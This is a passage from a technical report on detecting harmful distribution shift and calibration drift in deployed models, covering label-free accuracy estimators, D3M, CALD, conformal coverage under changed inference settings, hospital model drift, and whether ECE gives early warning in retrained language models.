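Garg and colleagues compared the methods on many datasets after applying temperature scaling. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. LIVING-17 combines ImageNet's animal classes into broader ones, so researchers can test a model on subgroups of a class that were absent from training, such as new breeds of dog.

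| Test data | Mean confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews, natural shift | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| LIVING-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| LIVING-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

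Thresholded confidence had the smallest error in every row, and an error of one or two points would be small enough for many alarms. On new subgroups, though, its error was 11.4 points, which could hide a serious loss of accuracy. The disagreement method was competitive on images but did very badly on the reviews, where plain mean confidence was off by only 2.4 points. An operator who chose a method by its results on one kind of data could easily choose the wrong one for another.

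### Why every method needs an assumption about the shift

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data without assumptions about the shift. This holds even for someone who knows the old distribution perfectly, labels included, and also knows the new distribution of inputs. The assumptions must determine how the new labels depend on the inputs, and anyone who knew that could build the best possible classifier.

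The data in their own example could have come from either covariate shift or label shift. A simpler example with patients shows the same thing. In the old data, half of the patients have a disease. Fever occurs in 90% of the ill and 30% of the well, and a model diagnoses the disease whenever there is a fever. The model is right for 80% of patients. Among patients with a fever, 75% are ill, and among those without one, 87.5% are well, so the model is calibrated if it gives these figures as its confidence.

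The share of patients with a fever then rises from 60% to 84%:

- Under covariate shift, patients with the same symptoms are as likely to be ill as before. Accuracy is 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875, or 77%.
- Under label shift, the disease has become more common but causes fever as often as before. A fever rate of 84% then means that 90% of patients are ill, and accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 88%.

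The model has become less accurate under covariate shift and more accurate under label shift, but the unlabelled data, predictions and confidences are identical. Mean confidence is 77% in both cases, which matches the true accuracy under covariate shift but is 11 points too low under label shift. An alarm set to go off when estimated accuracy falls by more than two points would go off in both cases, and the one under label shift would be false.

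The same limit applies to thresholded confidence. Garg and colleagues proved that this method recovers the true accuracy in a simple problem with one reliable and one misleading feature, when the misleading feature becomes more or less strongly associated with the right answer. But the method overestimates accuracy if the range of the reliable feature narrows.

### Alarms designed to ignore harmless shifts

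An alarm can work without an exact accuracy figure, as long as it goes off when accuracy falls and stays silent when the data change harmlessly. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) built such an alarm, called D3M, in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. It relies on the idea that many models may fit the training data equally well. If those models give different answers on new inputs, the training data did not determine the answers, so the deployed model may well be wrong.

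D3M works in three steps:

1. Developers train a classifier whose last layer produces a probability distribution over the raw scores for each class, so that repeated sampling gives slightly different predictions.
2. On batches of familiar data, they draw many sets of predictions and record the largest share of a batch on which any set disagrees with the classifier's average prediction. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
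3. After deployment, they compute the same figure for each new batch. An alarm sounds if it exceeds, for example, 90% of the figures from familiar batches.

D3M only needs disagreement to rise when accuracy falls, whereas the estimate from two networks needs disagreement to equal the error rate. D3M also needs no training data after deployment, which matters for hospitals with private records. Detectron, an older method, trains new models during monitoring to disagree and must keep the training data.

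Nguyen, Shui and colleagues tested batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs from three shifts known to harm performance, allowing a false-alarm rate of 10%. The shifts involved heart patients from different hospitals, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, and tissue scans from other hospitals (Camelyon17). The table gives the share of shifted batches that each method flagged.

| Shift | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
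|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Tissue scans | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

D3M performed about as well as Detectron, but its results varied a lot between runs. For heart disease, the standard deviation was 0.33 with batches of 50. According to the D3M paper, setting the method's sampling temperature too high can produce perfect detection along with the maximum rate of false alarms.

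The most realistic test used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. The researchers trained a model on patients from before 2018 and monitored it in six-month periods afterwards. Performance barely changed, and D3M raised few false alarms. They then trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients from other age groups. Performance clearly fell, and D3M and the rival methods all detected the harmful shift.

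The theory behind D3M assumes that the right answer to a given input never changes, so it doesn't cover concept shift. The theory also shows that D3M fails if the models that fit the training data can disagree more on familiar inputs than on new ones. The chance of detecting a harmful shift then stays close to the false-alarm rate, however much data D3M receives. A more accurate original model makes this failure less likely.

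### CALD and the cost of false alarms

CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), Nguyen and colleagues' alarm for tabular models, adapts the idea to *prior-fitted networks*. These models are trained on millions of synthetic tables. Given a labelled table and some new rows, they predict the labels of the new rows without further training. CALD needs the unlabelled batch under test and a small *anchor set* of familiar rows with known labels.

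CALD tests a batch by briefly retraining the model's final part to predict the anchor labels correctly while making its predictions on the batch differ from the original ones. If the batch resembles the anchor set, these two goals conflict, so the error on the anchor set stays high. If the batch is very different, retraining can achieve both, so an unusually *low* anchor error triggers the alarm.

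The mechanism shows up in a single training step. Let $g_a$ be the gradient for predicting the anchor labels, $g_e$ the gradient for contradicting the batch predictions, and $\eta$ the step size. The anchor error $L_a$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_a \approx -\eta\,\lVert g_a\rVert^2 - \eta\, g_a \cdot g_e.$$

The first term always lowers the error. On familiar batches, the gradients point in opposing directions, so $g_a \cdot g_e$ is negative and the second term cancels some of the improvement. On strongly shifted batches, the product is close to zero. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this partly to the model being less certain about its predictions on shifted data, which makes $g_e$ small. So CALD benefits from confidence falling under shift, even though it doesn't compute calibration. If the model stays confident while it is wrong, that part of the signal disappears.

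They tested CALD on 14 datasets with two prior-fitted networks, TabPFN and TabICL, and compared it with 15 other detectors. Each test used batches of 128 rows and a threshold that gave 5% false alarms on unshifted data. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which made seven shifts harmful and seven benign. Averaging their reported rates over the seven datasets of each kind gives this comparison:

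| Detector | Harmful shifts flagged | Benign shifts left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| CALD on TabPFN | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Plain softmax confidence | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| GradOrth, a gradient-based score | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| MMD, a distance between distributions | 0.94 | 0.17 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD offers the best trade-off, and on TabICL it flagged as many harmful shifts as plain confidence did and fewer benign ones. But the advantage is modest and depends on the model. With TabPFN, CALD flagged only 19% of the harmful batches of tissue scans, while plain confidence flagged 97%. A confidence threshold therefore remains a strong baseline for catching harmful shifts, and its main fault in this comparison is false alarms. On the Adult census data, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, the confidence threshold raised an alarm every time and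 CALD never did.

CALD has serious failures of its own. It flagged at least 92% of batches from a benign shift in diabetes records, even though accuracy rose by 2.3 points. It also flagged at least 98% of batches from a bank's marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points. That drop was just inside the limit for a benign shift, but an operator who would accept a drop of at most four points would have wanted the alarm.

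Nguyen and colleagues show why this kind of monitor cannot avoid some false alarms. A shift in the mix of inputs changes accuracy only by making the inputs the model gets wrong more or less common. But CALD reacts to changes anywhere in the data, including among inputs the model handles well. They also exclude pure label shift, concept shift, deliberately deceptive inputs and engineering errors from CALD's scope.

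CALD's response to mild shifts matters for early warning. Nguyen and colleagues gradually increased the share of an unusual group in a set of bird photographs. CALD's AUROC for telling shifted batches from familiar ones was at chance with no shift and rose as accuracy fell. CALD can therefore help show how much accuracy has been lost, but its signal is weakest at the start of a shift, when an operator would have the most time to act.

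### What a few labels can add

Labeling even a small share of cases removes much of the guesswork. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, note that monitors without labels can guarantee a false-alarm rate only under assumptions about calibration that are hard to check. Their method extends the sequential tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which rely on labels alone.

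A helper model supplies provisional labels for the unlabelled inputs, and a small number of true labels corrects for its mistakes. Suppose the deployed model's error rate on the unlabelled inputs is 12% when measured against the helper's labels. On the inputs with true labels, its error rate is 14% by the helper's labels but 20% by the true ones. The helper's labels therefore understate the error rate by six points, and the corrected estimate is 12 + 6 = 18%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the helper is, but a good helper makes it less noisy, so the evidence for an alarm builds up faster.

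The experiments used one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones at each time step. The alarm tracked the average error rate since deployment began and went off once it was statistically clear that this average had passed the permitted limit.

| Task | Limit passed | Alarm with helper labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
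| Language model given harder questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

In the image test, a rival method with no true labels never raised an alarm. With helper labels, the alarm still came about 160 steps late, after the image model had handled some 2,560 more inputs. Part of the delay comes from averaging in earlier results. The language model's harder questions began at step 200, but earlier good results kept the average within the limit for another 80 steps. A stronger helper shortened the delay. When the method adapted how much it relied on the helper, the alarm came on average at step 509 with a small open model as the helper and at step 450 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

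False alarms on the language task stayed below the target rate, but the targets were lenient. Most of the experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A stricter limit would require more evidence and so delay the alarm further.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the image test without a separate helper, using the deployed model's own confidence to fill in the missing labels. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 using true labels alone. Using confidence sped up detection somewhat without assuming it was calibrated, because the true labels corrected its errors.

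### Guarantees that depend on the model's settings

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of answers instead of just one. The set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%, called its *coverage*. This guarantee holds even when the model's confidence is badly calibrated, so the method seems to avoid the problem.

Suppose a developer has 99 labelled questions. For each, they compute a score that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability, such as one minus that probability. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as a threshold. For each new question, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which would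 put the right answer in the set.

The argument requires the old and new scores to be *exchangeable*, which means their order carries no information. A shift in the inputs or a change in how the model runs can break this. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the trained models and the questions the same and changed only *quantization*, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, and temperature, which makes the model's probabilities more or less extreme.

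They tested eight small language models with 12 combinations of these settings. In the main test, the deployed models used 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5, and the target coverage was 90%. The table gives average coverage when the threshold came from the same settings, from the other 11 combinations (averaged), and from the worst of those 11.

| Benchmark | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
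|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, hard exam questions | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14, topic classification | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

On a fourth benchmark, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. The gap between coverage and the target therefore depends heavily on the task, and on DBpedia-14 it also varied widely between models.

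Lowering the temperature can by itself remove the right answer from the set. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the right one has a raw score one point below the wrong one. The right answer gets a probability of 0.38 at a temperature of 2 but only 0.12 at 0.5, so a threshold of 0.30 would include it at the higher temperature and exclude it at the lower one. The model's first choice is the same at both temperatures, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem.

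Checking coverage directly requires labels, just as checking calibration does. Doula and Mühlhäuser restored the target coverage in nearly all cases by computing a threshold for each combination of settings and using the most cautious one, but the resulting prediction sets were larger and so less informative. An operator who controls the settings can more simply record them and recompute the threshold whenever they change. But someone who uses a model through another company's service may not learn that the settings have changed.

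## Does calibration get worse before accuracy does?

An operator with a labelled probe set can compute calibration and accuracy from the same answers and see which changes first. Sometimes calibration does, but the clearest claim that it consistently changes first concerns language models retrained on their own output, and the figures behind that claim conflict. In hospital models, calibration has worsened for years while the models continued to rank patients as well as before.

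### The arithmetic of a lead

The confidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so between two tests

$$\Delta\,\text{gap} = \Delta\,\text{confidence} - \Delta\,\text{accuracy}.$$

If confidence stays the same, as in state C of the earlier example, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows only as accuracy falls. For calibration to get worse first, confidence must change while accuracy is still steady. The table shows both patterns for a model tested four times.

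| Test | Accuracy | Constant confidence | Gap | Rising confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.90 | +0.06 | 0.96 | +0.12 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.90 | +0.14 | 0.97 | +0.21 |

With constant confidence, the gap opens at test 3, when accuracy falls. With rising confidence, it opens at test 2.

ECE can also rise while mean confidence and overall accuracy stay the same. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 0.70 confidence and gets 70% right. After an update, it gives half its answers at 0.90 and half at 0.50, and still gets 70% right in each half. The confidence gap is still zero, but ECE has risen from 0 to 0.20. ECE also rises if errors move from one confidence bin to another without becoming more common overall.

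Comparing percentage changes can make calibration seem to worsen before accuracy does. If a slightly overconfident model's accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, its ECE might rise from 0.02 to 0.04. ECE has doubled while accuracy has fallen by about 2%, but both changes come from the same 20 extra errors in 1,000 answers. An alarm set for a 50% rise in ECE would go off after accuracy fell by one point, well before an alarm set for a five-point fall in accuracy. The operator could get the same early warning by making the accuracy alarm more sensitive.

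Some shifts affect calibration much more than accuracy. Roitman (2026) states in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practical guide to fast decision models, that calibration generally degrades faster than accuracy under shift. His invented example is a model that estimates the probability that a social media post is unsafe. When unsafe posts become more common, the odds that any given post is unsafe roughly double. Posts that the model rates at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are now unsafe 35%, 59%, 76% and 90% of the time, so ECE rises from 0.01 to 0.15.

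Suppose the four groups are equally large and the model calls a post unsafe when its estimate is above 0.5. Overall accuracy then falls only from 70% to 68%, because the model becomes less accurate on the two groups it calls safe but more accurate on the two it calls unsafe. If the shift continued until the odds had quadrupled, accuracy would be 64% and ECE about 0.26. An operator who tolerated a five-point loss of accuracy would therefore have seen ECE rise well before accuracy fell that far.

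A rise in ECE could give early warning, but only if the shift is gradual and continues in a harmful direction. The rise doesn't show whether the shift will continue or whether it will reduce accuracy. An operator with labelled posts could also detect the change by counting how many are unsafe.

For rare events, the same kind of shift can raise accuracy. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients an average risk of 10% for some complication, with no patient above 50%, and 100 of them develop it. At a threshold of 50%, the model predicts no complication for anyone and is right 90% of the time. Care then improves and the event rate falls to 5%, but the predicted risks don't change. Accuracy rises to 95%, even though the model now overstates risk twofold. AUROC is unchanged if the patients who still have complications rank as high among the others as before.

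The model has become *underconfident* in its answer "no complication", with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.95. An ECE alarm would go off, but accuracy would not fall afterwards. The alarm could still be useful, because doctors may act on the risk figure itself. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of recommending a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. If the model overstates that risk, many patients will have biopsies they don't need.

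### Hospital models that drift for years

The nine-year kidney study mentioned earlier came close to the rare-event case. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built the seven models from admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, and all of them increasingly overpredicted risk in later patients. According to Van Calster and colleagues, AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75 while the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If the average predicted risk had stayed at 7.7%, the models would have overstated the actual risk by about a quarter at the end.

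The amount of drift depended on the modeling method. Overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and neural network models. In the thesis *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) found a similar pattern in models that predict death within 30 days of admission, except that one penalized form of regression drifted about as little as the random forest. Because the models drifted by different amounts under the same changes in patients, a calibration alarm would have gone off at different times depending on the method.

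Van Calster and colleagues also describe EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%. By the end, deaths had fallen to 2.8% but predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, so the predicted risk went from 1.4 times the actual death rate to 2.7 times. Patients had become older on average, while anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. Over the same period, AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline.

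Calibration drifted in both cases, but no loss of discrimination followed within about a decade. Anyone who took the drift as a sign that the model would soon stop separating high-risk from low-risk patients would have been wrong each year. These studies support the view of Van Calster and colleagues that calibration is typically more fragile than discrimination, but they do not show that a loss of calibration predicts a later loss of discrimination.

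Clinical researchers often describe miscalibration with two numbers from the equation

$$\text{logit}\,\mathbb{P}(\text{event}) = a + b\,\text{logit}(\hat{p}),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted risk and logit is the logarithm of the odds. A calibrated model has an *intercept* $a$ of 0 and a *slope* $b$ of 1. A negative intercept with a slope of 1 means that predicted risks are too high throughout. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme.

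*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care patients in Silesia between 2010 and 2020, uses these numbers to separate two kinds of drift. In *level drift*, the baseline risk changes but the relative importance of the predictors doesn't, so re-estimating one number repairs the model. In *structural drift*, the importance of the predictors changes, and the model needs refitting. When the researchers tested their model on later patients, the slope stayed near 1 and discrimination held, but the intercept moved and the model overpredicted deaths. This was level drift, even though 15 of 37 adjusted associations between predictors and death differed significantly between periods, because the changes partly cancelled out.

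Calibration can also fail without an obvious shift. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports a test of a finished model on 152 later patients. Neither the outcome nor any of the six predictors differed significantly from the original data. AUROC was 0.88, but the calibration slope was only 0.58 and the model overestimated risk on average. A monitor that tracked only the inputs would probably have missed the miscalibration. The sample is small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the slope was 0.45 to 0.79.

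A loss of calibration doesn't always make a model less useful. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that AUROC was stable but calibration shifted in some models of delirium and sepsis. The shifts had no effect on clinical usefulness as the researchers measured it.

A model can appear miscalibrated because it is helping patients. If doctors treat the patients it rates as high-risk and the treatment works, fewer of those patients have the event, and the model appears to overpredict. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment. If an operator then recalibrated the model downwards, doctors might treat fewer of the patients it was helping.

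Systems that monitor calibration directly are useful, but they don't show whether calibration gets worse before accuracy does. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes an alert system that compares predictions with outcomes as they become available. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) proposes a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small pieces of evidence of miscalibration and signals when the total passes a threshold. In one of the paper's illustrations, calibration fails at time 200 and the chart signals shortly afterwards. Both systems detect miscalibration after it begins, and whether it begins before accuracy falls depends on the shift.

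### The claim that retrained language models give a lead

Du and colleagues' claim of early warning concerns models that change through training, where confidence has more opportunity to move first. In their main example, Du and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems. In each round, 30% of the training data was synthetic text from the previous round's model, and they deliberately didn't filter out wrong solutions. They reported these results:

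| Round | Accuracy | ECE | Rise in ECE since round 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.1% | 0.08 | – |
| 1 | 23.8% | 0.14 | 75% |
| 2 | 21.3% | 0.21 | 163% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 0.28 | 250% |

The confidence gap grew from 0.05 to 0.11 in the first round, which implies that mean confidence rose from about 29% to 35% while accuracy barely changed. This is consistent with calibration getting worse before accuracy does. Du and colleagues suggest that the model first learns wrong patterns too weakly to change many answers, but strongly enough to raise its confidence. Another round of synthetic data would then reinforce those patterns until they replace correct ones. They didn't test this explanation by looking inside the models.

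However, three other tables in the same paper give an accuracy of 19.3%, not 23.8%, for what appears to be the same condition (the same model and mathematics test after one round with 30% synthetic data). The paper doesn't explain the difference.

If 19.3% is correct, calibration did not get worse before accuracy did. Accuracy would have fallen by 4.8 points in the same round that ECE rose, a drop Du and colleagues mark as statistically significant. With mean confidence unchanged at 29.1%, the confidence gap would be 0.098, close to the reported 0.11. Most of the increase in miscalibration would then come from the loss of accuracy, as in the constant-confidence column of the first table. Accuracy would also have risen to 21.3% in the next round, which contradicts the steady decline that the early warning supposedly predicted.

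The paper is also inconsistent about the length of the lead. Its summary of findings gives two to three generations and its conclusion gives one to two, but the table of rounds shows only one. The experiments stopped after three rounds, so a lead of three would have been hard to observe.

Du and colleagues recommend investigating when ECE rises by more than 50%. They report that 91% of such rises preceded a significant loss of accuracy in the next round (precision) and that 87% of these losses followed such a rise (recall). They don't give the counts behind these percentages. Only the second and third rounds can show whether an alarm came before a later decline, and those rounds made up only about 60 of the roughly 300 training runs, all with the same model size and on two tasks.

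They also don't describe any separate runs for testing the 50% threshold after choosing it, and they don't compare it with a rule that always predicts a decline. Such a rule could be quite precise if most of the continued runs declined. Their second threshold, a rise of more than 100%, is supposed to indicate that accuracy will probably drop soon. In the table above, ECE passes it only in round 2, when accuracy has already dropped.

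The other signals they tried did no better. The diversity of the model's output fell at the same time as accuracy, and *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, sometimes improved as performance got worse. No one appears to have independently replicated the ECE result. Until someone resolves the conflict between 23.8% and 19.3%, the result is a reason to rerun the experiment but a weak basis for a monitoring rule.

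### Confidence can rise while a model improves

Confidence also changes in models that aren't failing, even if it changes before accuracy in some that are. In *Phases of Uncertainty*, Durai (2025) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on Wikipedia text for 3,000 steps from each of five random starting points. At regular checkpoints, Durai measured the calibration of the model's next-word predictions on Wikipedia text and on news articles, which served as out-of-distribution data.

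Durai measured confidence by how far the predicted probabilities were from uniform. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a prediction with entropy $H$, this distance is $\log V - H$. It is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the probability concentrates on fewer tokens.

| Part of training | Distance from uniform | ECE, Wikipedia | ECE, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 50–1,500 | 9.471 | 0.0049 | 0.033 |
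| Steps 1,550–2,900 | 9.523 | 0.0058 | 0.040 |
| Steps 2,950–3,000 | 9.529 | 0.0057 | 0.040 |

In all five runs, confidence rose as calibration worsened, and calibration did not recover by the end. ECE rose by 0.7 percentage points on news but by less than 0.1 points on familiar text, a relative increase of about 18% (23.4% according to the paper). The rise in ECE is more informative than the rise in confidence between phases. Durai used the confidence curve to set the phase boundaries, so that rise is partly a result of how the study defined the phases.

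The study doesn't report accuracy, so it can't show whether calibration worsened first. Durai notes that the model's loss, which training is meant to reduce, was still falling. An alarm on rising confidence or ECE might therefore have gone off while the model was getting better at its task, much as in Guo and colleagues' image classifier. RLHF can also change calibration. To interpret an ECE alarm on a newly trained model, an operator needs to know how much ECE changes in healthy training.

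*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) shows how to make that comparison experimentally, although for a different signal. Wang trained a small Qwen language model normally for 300 steps, then made four copies. One continued normally, one trained with far too high a learning rate, one trained on eight repeated examples, and one trained on a different kind of data at a raised learning rate. Every ten steps, Wang measured the model's loss on held-out text and several statistics of its internal representations. Wang therefore knew when the damage began and had a healthy copy for comparison.

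Wang repeated this with three random seeds, setting the alarm thresholds on two healthy runs and testing them on the third seed. The internal alarm detected all three kinds of damage within 10 to 60 steps. But in only one of nine cases did it go off before the held-out loss crossed its own threshold, and then by a single ten-step interval. It also gave a false alarm on every healthy test run.

These results suggest held-out loss as a demanding baseline for calibration alarms, though they don't concern calibration themselves. Held-out loss needs no separate labels for a language model, because the next word serves as the label. It also penalizes confident mistakes, so it responds to some of the same changes as ECE. A useful calibration alarm would have to go off before either accuracy or held-out loss gets worse, and not go off on healthy runs that weren't used to set its threshold. Du and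 colleagues' experiment doesn't meet this standard.

### Long conversations that fail quietly

The closest test of early warning in an unchanged language model gave a negative result. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) created 100-turn conversations in which a model had to track something, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Each turn reported new events and asked a question, and a separate program computed the exact answer. The distribution shift is in the model's context, which fills with old messages and its own earlier replies, including the wrong ones.

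Şenol tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B on 30 conversations each. The models answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns, but only about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy after turn 20 was just 10% to 14% even in conversations where the questions stayed easy throughout, so harder questions did not cause the drop. In those same conversations, accuracy after turn 20 was 82% to 86% when the model received a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation history.

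The signals Şenol monitored were properties of the replies that seem likely to deteriorate when a model gets confused:

- *Consistency* is how often repeated answers to the same question agree.
- *Coherence* is the absence of contradictions between consecutive steps of the reasoning.
- *Stability* is how similar the wording of the repeated replies is.

For GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data on all three, the averages changed as follows:

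| | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved. Consistency fell mostly after accuracy had already collapsed. Şenol's explanation is that a model can reason coherently and repeatedly from a wrong figure in its history. If a model wrongly records 40 crates in a warehouse, later sums based on that figure can agree with one another and all be wrong.

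Şenol did not measure calibration, but consistency is a form of sample agreement, so it can serve as a rough stand-in for confidence. By that measure, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.18 to 0.56, a large loss of calibration. But the gap grew because accuracy fell by 0.53 while agreement fell by only 0.15, so it would have given no warning before accuracy fell. Şenol also did not test entropy computed from token probabilities, which might behave differently.

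Şenol counted a signal as an early warning only if it went off before an accuracy alarm in the same conversation, kept to a set false-alarm rate and worked across models. No signal met all three conditions. The initial collapse was especially hard to catch because it began at the first turn, before a monitor had a baseline of normal behavior.

Şenol therefore also tested monitors on the conversations with correct summaries, where accuracy stayed high until the questions became harder at scheduled points. One monitor compared coherence with its level in the first 30 turns:

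| Model | Scheduled changes that coherence detected | Coherence first, when both alarms sounded | Median timing of coherence alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 18 | 3 of 5 | 1 turn before accuracy alarm |
| Llama-3 70B | 5 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 27 turns after |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 of 18 | 1 of 7 | 10 turns after |

A researcher who tested only GPT-4o-mini might have reported a small lead, but the other two models show that it doesn't generalize. The models tested are well behind the strongest available in late 2026, and Şenol notes that even the hardest questions were too easy to test a stronger open model. The result therefore shows that conversations can fail without a warning from these signals, but not how often current systems fail this way.

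### How many answers it takes to see a change

A signal can also fail because there is too little data. Şenol calculated the smallest drop in accuracy that a monitor could reliably detect even if it knew every right answer. Suppose accuracy is $p_0$ before a change and $p_1$ after it, and the monitor averages the last $W$ turns of $m$ conversations. The number of answers is then $mW$, and a single answer has standard deviation $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. The smallest detectable drop is

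$$\delta = \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_{\beta}\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, $\beta$ is the required chance of detection and $z_q$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$.

The first term sets the alarm threshold far enough below normal accuracy to avoid most false alarms. With normal accuracy at 80%, a window of 20 turns and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 0.80 − 1.645 × 0.40/√20, or about 65%. If accuracy then falls to 70%, the window average will fall below 65% and trigger the alarm only about a third of the time. The second term is the further drop in accuracy needed to raise the detection rate to 80%.

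| Conversations pooled | Smallest detectable drop, one check | Smallest detectable drop, 67 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The last column spreads the 5% false-alarm allowance over a check at every turn from 34 to 100. The calculation assumes that answers are independent, and Şenol notes that positive dependence between turns would make detection even harder. In simulations of the monitors Şenol actually used, they reached 80% detection within 33 turns of a single conversation only when accuracy fell by about 0.5. Pooling many users' conversations helps an operator notice that a system is getting worse, but it can't identify which conversation is failing.

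ECE needs even more data, and small samples bias it upwards. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the share of right answers in each bin will differ from the model's confidence by chance. ECE adds up the sizes of these differences without their signs, so they can't cancel. With $n$ answers in $M$ equal bins, and a true accuracy of $p$ in each bin, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of approximately

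$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,M}{n}}.$$

With ten bins and 80% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model would still show an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.07 on 200 answers, 0.02 on 2,000 and 0.007 on 20,000 because of sampling noise. A window of 20 turns would leave two answers per bin and an average ECE of about 0.26.

This bias can look like a loss of calibration. Suppose a model stays perfectly calibrated while its accuracy and confidence both fall from 90% to 70%. Answers at 70% accuracy vary more by chance than answers at 90%, so on a probe set of 200 questions its expected ECE rises from about 0.05 to 0.08. That rise passes Du and colleagues' 50% threshold even though calibration hasn't changed. Their mathematics test had 1,319 questions, for which chance would produce an ECE of at most about 0.03. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to explain their rise from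 0.08 to 0.14.

An operator can estimate the bias by simulation. The simulation marks each answer right or wrong at random, using the model's stated confidence as the probability that it is right, then computes ECE. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get, and only an ECE above that range is evidence of miscalibration. Using the same questions and bins for every test also makes the results easier to compare. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* used bins with equal numbers of patients in its calibration plots, which avoids noise from nearly empty bins.

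The confidence gap is easier to estimate. Positive and negative errors cancel out, so the gap has no such bias, and for a calibrated model the gap's sampling error is no larger than that of accuracy.

Rarer errors require a larger probe set. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. For a model that gets 2% of its answers wrong, that means 5,000 to 10,000 labelled answers for each reliable check.

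## Does the loss of calibration after post-training signal worse behavior?

The loss of calibration after post-training usually does not signal worse behavior. *Post-training*, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, tends to make the model overconfident, but it also tends to make it more accurate and better behaved. An operator who compared calibration before and after post-training would often get a false alarm. The operator could instead use calibration after post-training as the baseline and watch for changes from it, but there is little evidence on how a post-trained model's calibration responds to unfamiliar inputs.

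### From pretrained models to assistants
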